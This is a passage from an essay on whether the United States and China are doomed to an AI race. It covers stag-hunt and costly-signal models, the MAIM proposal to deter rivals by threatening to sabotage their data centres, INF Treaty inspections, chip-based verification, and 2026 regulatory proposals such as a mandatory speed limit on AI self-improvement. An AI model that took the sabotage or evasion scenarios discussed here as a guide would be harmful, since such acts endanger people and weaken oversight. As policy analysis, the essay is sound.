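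Leaders act on the value they believe C has. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that this value is rising and cites warnings from researchers, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This is better evidence of what researchers and the public believe than of what the current leaders of the two countries believe. The paper's main American example is an order President Biden signed in 2023, and Trump still resisted new guardrails after the accidents of summer 2026. The paper's model also lets each country choose only once, as does the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

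### Does talk of a race help to start one?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, like the run on a healthy bank that Merton described. If American leaders say a race is under way and act accordingly, China may conclude that the United States will not hold back. China then has a reason to race, and if it does, the Americans will appear to have been right.

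In a stag hunt, hostile rhetoric can lead a country to race. Under the fourth version of the payoffs, a country that thinks its rival has a 50 per cent chance of holding back expects 2.5 from holding back itself and 2 from racing. If hostile speeches lower its estimate to 30 per cent, it expects 1.5 from holding back and 1.6 from racing, so it races. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same speeches would change nothing because the country would already be racing. People who worry about race rhetoric therefore assume that cooperation is still possible.

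Some people who warn about China gain from the warning. AI companies have argued against regulation by saying it would help China, as OpenAI did in opposing rules on training AI with copyrighted material. Rendall and colleagues compare such lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The companies' claims may be true, but their interest in making them is a reason to look for independent evidence.

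There is little direct evidence that talk of a race has changed Chinese policy. Beijing objected strongly to Amodei's essay but still agreed to the AI dialogue less than two weeks later. Chip controls probably matter more than speeches, because they affect what Chinese companies can build. American leaders would also find it hard to discuss the controls honestly without mentioning competition with China.

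### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a different way to prevent a race, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each country would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to giving its owner control over everyone else. The country would start with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks if necessary, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every country expected its rivals to do this, none would gain by racing. Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that making such threats is cheaper and more likely to work than trying to win.

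MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side refrains from a nuclear attack because the other could retaliate. But MAIM requires a country to attack first, while its rival is still developing a technology, which makes preventive attack part of the system.

Under Powell's formula, which is only a rough guide here, a preventive war that would destroy half of what two sides are fighting over makes sense only when power is about to shift by 100 percentage points. Nuclear war would destroy more than that, which helps explain why nuclear powers rarely attack each other to stop a rival's rise. Sabotage that destroyed only 5 per cent would make sense when power was about to shift by about 5 points. Sabotage that does little damage is therefore a more believable threat than war, but countries would also have reason to use it more often.

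The danger of escalation should make them more careful. If an act of sabotage had a one-in-ten chance of starting a war that destroyed 90 per cent, the necessary shift would rise to about 16 points. (These figures still make sabotage look too attractive, because Powell's formula assumes that an attack settles the matter, while sabotage only delays the rival.)

In a 2025 working paper, RAND's Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash studied whether such attacks are likely. Rendall and colleagues cite it when they argue that it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a country would be most likely to take a similar risk if a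 rival's AI were clearly improving itself faster and faster.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND among the critics who think MAIM could be unstable, and add reasons of their own. AI may help developers protect their data centres so well that hackers can't get in, which would leave missiles as the only credible threat. A country might also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there, especially if both sides had begun to hide their work. MAIM also works only if both sides believe in it. A government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously may not understand why its rival is threatening to attack a data centre, and may carry on.

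They don't completely reject deterrence by threatening data centres, because a race also raises the risk of nuclear war and they can't tell which risk is greater. Deterrence could delay the most dangerous systems long enough for safety research to catch up. The delay would end once better algorithms and chips let developers train such systems without large data centres, because there would no longer be an obvious target to threaten.

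## What lets insecure rivals cooperate?

Threats to sabotage a rival's data centres might delay a race, but they would leave both countries just as frightened. Other remedies reduce the fear or make cooperation safe despite it. The families in the valley could make it matter less who is stronger, find out what the other wants, or make sure they would notice preparations for an attack in time to respond.

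### Safety that does not depend on rank

Computer security is the closest thing AI developers have to a defensive wall. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its training delay. These fixes make its models harder to steal and threaten nobody directly. But security also helps a leader keep its lead by making its models harder to copy, so a rival that was counting on catching up may feel less safe.

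A third party can also help rivals cooperate by protecting both sides. The political scientist Barbara Walter (1997) found in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that negotiations ended 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 but only 20 per cent of civil wars. She argued that the sides in a civil war have to disarm and share one state, which leaves each defenceless if the other cheats. Settlements were much more likely to succeed when an outside power promised to protect both sides while they disarmed. Outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that already look promising, so their help may not explain the whole difference. Governments could protect AI companies from one another in this way, but there is no higher authority to do the same for the United States and China.

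Rivals can also share what they gain. Suppose two families with a k of 3/4 agree that each will give the other 30 per cent of its harvest. Without the agreement, staying home while the neighbour works on the dyke is worth 1.5 to a family, and working together is worth 1. With the agreement, the family that stays home ends up with 2.7 cartloads and its neighbour with 2.3, an outcome the family values at 2.7 − 0.75 × 2.3 = 0.975. Working together is still worth 1, so the family does slightly better by working. The same is true if its neighbour stays home.

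France, West Germany and four other countries tried something similar in 1951, when they put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority, partly so that France would no longer fear German steel. American troops in West Germany also reassured the French. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The boys at Robbers Cave could pull a truck together without relying on a promise. Sharing an AI developer's winnings is harder, because the winner of an AI race would have to keep its promise after it no longer needed help.

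### Signals an aggressor could not afford

An aggressor can promise peace as easily as anyone else. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Andrew Kydd argued that a state can prove its good intentions with a gesture that would require too great a sacrifice from an aggressive state.

Suppose the downstream family will dismiss its guards only if it is sure that the upstream family is peaceful. The upstream family can try to win this trust by selling horses. If it is frightened, trust is worth 2 because it can dismiss its own guards too, but it loses protection worth 0.2 with each horse it sells. If it is aggressive, trust is worth 3 because it can raid an unguarded farm, but each horse it sells makes the raid worth 0.5 less.

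| Horses sold | Frightened family's net gain | Aggressive family's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 |
| **8** | 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| **11** | 2 − 2.2 = −0.2 | 3 − 5.5 = −2.5 |

Either kind of family would sell three horses, so a neighbour can't learn from that sale which kind it faces. Only a frightened family would sell eight, and neither kind would sell eleven. A neighbour that sees eight sold can therefore safely dismiss its own guards.

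The signal works because horses are more useful for raiding than for defence. If the family burned money instead, an aggressor would burn up to 3 to be trusted and a frightened family only up to 2, so an aggressor would match any amount that a frightened family would burn. For a signal to separate the two, the ratio of the aggressor's loss from sending it to the frightened family's loss must be greater than the same ratio for their gains from being trusted. Here the ratios are 2.5 for losses and 1.5 for gains.

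Mikhail Gorbachev sent a signal of this kind in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, along with troops trained to force river crossings. A government that planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those forces much more than one that feared an invasion.

The psychologist Charles Osgood had suggested how rivals could begin when neither dared to make such a large gesture. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he recommended that one side announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule and invite the other to reciprocate. If the other side does, the concessions get bigger. The first side always keeps enough force to defend itself. The upstream family might sell two horses, wait for its neighbour to dismiss a guard, and then sell two more. The neighbour should keep most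 of its guards until the later sales, because an aggressor could sell the first few horses and then attack.

President Kennedy tried a small concession in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the speech, and by August the two countries and Britain had signed a treaty that allowed only underground tests. This is modest evidence for Osgood's method, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments a few months earlier, and both had recently finished large series of tests, so they gave up little by stopping.

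### Inspection under the 1987 INF Treaty

Rivals that distrust each other can cooperate if each would notice cheating soon enough to respond, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of delayed detection. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in this way under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

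These missiles had frightened both sides. In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit any capital in Western Europe. From 1983, NATO deployed American cruise missiles and the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes, leaving Soviet leaders very little time to tell an attack from a false alarm. Eliminating the missiles made both sides less afraid of a surprise attack. Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on the military.

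Cheating offered little advantage. Each country kept thousands of longer-range nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles could not have won a war. In Jervis's terms, neither side had much to lose from misplaced trust.

The treaty gave each side several ways to check on the other:

| Inspection | What the inspectors did |
|---|---|
| **Baseline** | Compared the missiles at each declared site with lists the two governments had exchanged |
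| **Elimination** | Watched the other side burn, blow up or cut up its missiles |
| **Close-out** | Confirmed that a base or factory had stopped all banned activity |
| **Short notice** | Visited declared sites up to 20 times a year at first, and later 15 and then 10 times |
| **Factory gates** | Lived beside one missile plant in each country and checked what left it |

A complete ban made cheating easier to prove. If each side had been allowed to keep 100 missiles, inspectors would have had to find and count them all, but under the ban a single missile was a violation. The hardest case was the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which also made a legal intercontinental missile that partly resembled the SS-20. Inspectors there used X-ray equipment to tell the two apart without taking the missile out of its canister.

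The United States at first demanded the right to inspect almost any suspicious site. When Soviet negotiators proved willing to accept very intrusive inspections, American officials began to worry about Soviet inspectors visiting secret sites in the United States, and Washington dropped the demand. Both governments settled for inspections that could catch important cheating while still protecting most of their secrets.

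The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained in 2018 how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometres. Each test could look legal unless an observer knew that both used the same missile.

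Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, could build as many of these missiles as it liked. The United States had detected the cheating without inspectors, but five years of protests after the public accusation had not stopped it.

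### Could inspectors check an AI agreement?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that a treaty on AI would help whichever side cheated. They say American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not have to. China would also gain from slowing everyone down, in their view, because it is behind. They add that a dishonest government can use a treaty to learn about its rival's technology, and they point to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and a poor Soviet record on arms control.

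The 9M729 missile supports Dodge and Hochberg's warning about Russia. But the Soviet Union also destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did, while American inspectors watched. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say other governments knew about the German violations but lacked the will to respond, so better inspection would not have been enough. Their argument is strongest against an agreement that relies on each country to police its own companies.

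A hidden AI project might give its owner a decisive lead if AI progress accelerated sharply, whereas a few missiles hidden in violation of the INF Treaty could not have decided a war. An AI agreement would therefore need faster detection than the INF Treaty did, even though AI is harder to inspect than missiles.

Dodge and Hochberg think inspecting it is almost impossible. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. They also argue that nobody can set inspectable limits on computing time, talent or a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. (Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part of the paper that makes these points, with editing by Dodge and Hochberg.)

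Chips and electricity are easier to check than software. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep a tamper-resistant record of the work they do, which inspectors could compare with the training a developer had declared. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre had done forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would include at least one about 95 per cent of the time.

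Sampling can't find chips in an undeclared building, so inspectors would also have to track chip sales. Dodge and Hochberg describe a case in Singapore in which three men allegedly misled suppliers about where servers containing restricted chips were going. Such smuggling would make an agreement harder to enforce. It also weakens the stricter export controls that Dodge and Hochberg recommend instead, since those depend on knowing where chips end up.

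Software creates a harder problem. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, a fixed limit on computing power would, after two years, allow the performance that once required eight times as much. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the research that produces better methods.

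Inspectors who could read a company's code or copy its weights could also steal them. One solution is to let inspectors confirm only a narrow fact, as at Votkinsk. In Shavit's scheme, each chip would record a digital fingerprint of the model during training, and the developer would later show that the declared training produced the same fingerprint. This protects more secrets than giving a foreign government the model, but it still requires trust in the chips and the checking equipment.

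### Amodei's principles for American law

A government can inspect its own companies much more easily than a foreign country's, and it can punish those that cheat. In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a US law on the most advanced models, known as frontier models:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
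- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** All frontier AI companies, not just Anthropic, would have to give outside evaluators roughly an employee's access.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** The wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to improve future ones would become compulsory, and a regulator could extend it.
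- **Pacing the frontier.** The law would slow the development of more powerful models.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to stop a company from training, releasing or internally using a model that poses an unacceptable risk. A binding law would make restraint more attractive, since a careful company would know that its American rivals had to follow the same rules. Evaluators embedded in the companies could make that assurance more believable. They might see whether a model has already spent a month designing its successor, which an outsider testing the finished model can't. The evaluation group METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic, and reported the next month that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

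The waiting period would slow progress less than it might appear. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The delays are short because the older models still in use would be only slightly worse than the new ones. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two".

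In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a similar estimate, in which a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to models with much greater capabilities, a company might avoid it by upgrading in small steps.

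Lifland would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei's approach is to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities, which requires regulators to judge how safe a model is. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature for those judgments to avoid disputes. Computing power is easier to measure, though a company could still mislabel research as something else.

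Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could make stricter rules. According to Mowshowitz, he also argues that the United States can take reasonable precautions because it has an advantage over China and other ways to slow China down. That may allow a delay of a few months, but if making AI safe takes many years, as Lifland expects, the American lead is too short.

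### A standards body for AI companies

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a different kind of overseer in July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers. AI companies would pay for most of the new body, and independent technical experts would sit on its board. Companies would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

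Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's proposed watchdog with Amodei's preference for a government agency like the one that regulates aviation. Hassabis wanted most of the watchdog's board members to be independent and hoped it would start work before the end of 2026.

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and had first wanted federal oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). They now reportedly plan to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group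 Takes Shape*).

That change removes much of what makes FINRA effective. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA. FINRA can fine or expel them, and a government commission supervises it. A company could leave a voluntary AI body when the rules became expensive, and its rivals would know this.

Competition law is another obstacle. American law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay better models could look like that. A safety motive may not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding as a way to prevent cheap, dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Sharing test methods would probably carry less legal risk than agreeing on a pace of development. A law that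 set the pace would avoid most of the problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

The companies might also use the body to protect themselves from newcomers. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that cynics see the recent caution as an attempt to "pull up the drawbridge". Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models are below the frontier, but a start-up that reached the frontier would face tests its larger rivals had helped design. He wants the body to develop its own secret tests later, which would reduce this advantage. A waiting period is less open to the objection because it holds back the company with the newest model and gives others time to catch up.

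President Trump and six AI companies signed a separate accord on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary.

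### Proposals for an international slowdown

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, sets out an international effort to slow AI development. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast, whereas *Plan A* has a different goal. In *Plan A*, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. But *How to pace the US frontier*, also by the AI Futures Project, suggests that starting with domestic rules may be better.

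Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to build superintelligence regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while also trying to slow China down.

A pause in AI development could help show China that the United States wants security rather than dominance, because a government seeking dominance would lose more by pausing. But the signal would be weakened because the United States would keep its chips and could restart at any time. China might also see a pause combined with tighter chip controls as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking cooperation on safety. Keeping them offers more protection if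 China is aggressive, but if China is frightened, it makes American restraint less convincing.

Anthropic's six-week training delay is an even weaker signal. Lifland's modelling suggests it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a stricter arrangement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, tracked AI chips and checked how their owners used them. The coalition would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. The ban addresses the problem of better algorithms, but governments would have to monitor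 researchers as well as data centres.

No government has accepted anything close to this. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. The Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a signatory can keep developing AI at full speed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

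The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The compact does not yet bind anyone, but Britain plans to pursue it while leading the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The United States and China, the two countries missing from the Paris Call, both belong to the G20, so the talks could include them.

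The United States and China could start working on verification before they agree to slow AI development. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of checking compliance. American and Chinese engineers could test chip records at a few data centres that contain nothing secret. Each government could then learn what the other's inspectors would see before it had to let them in.
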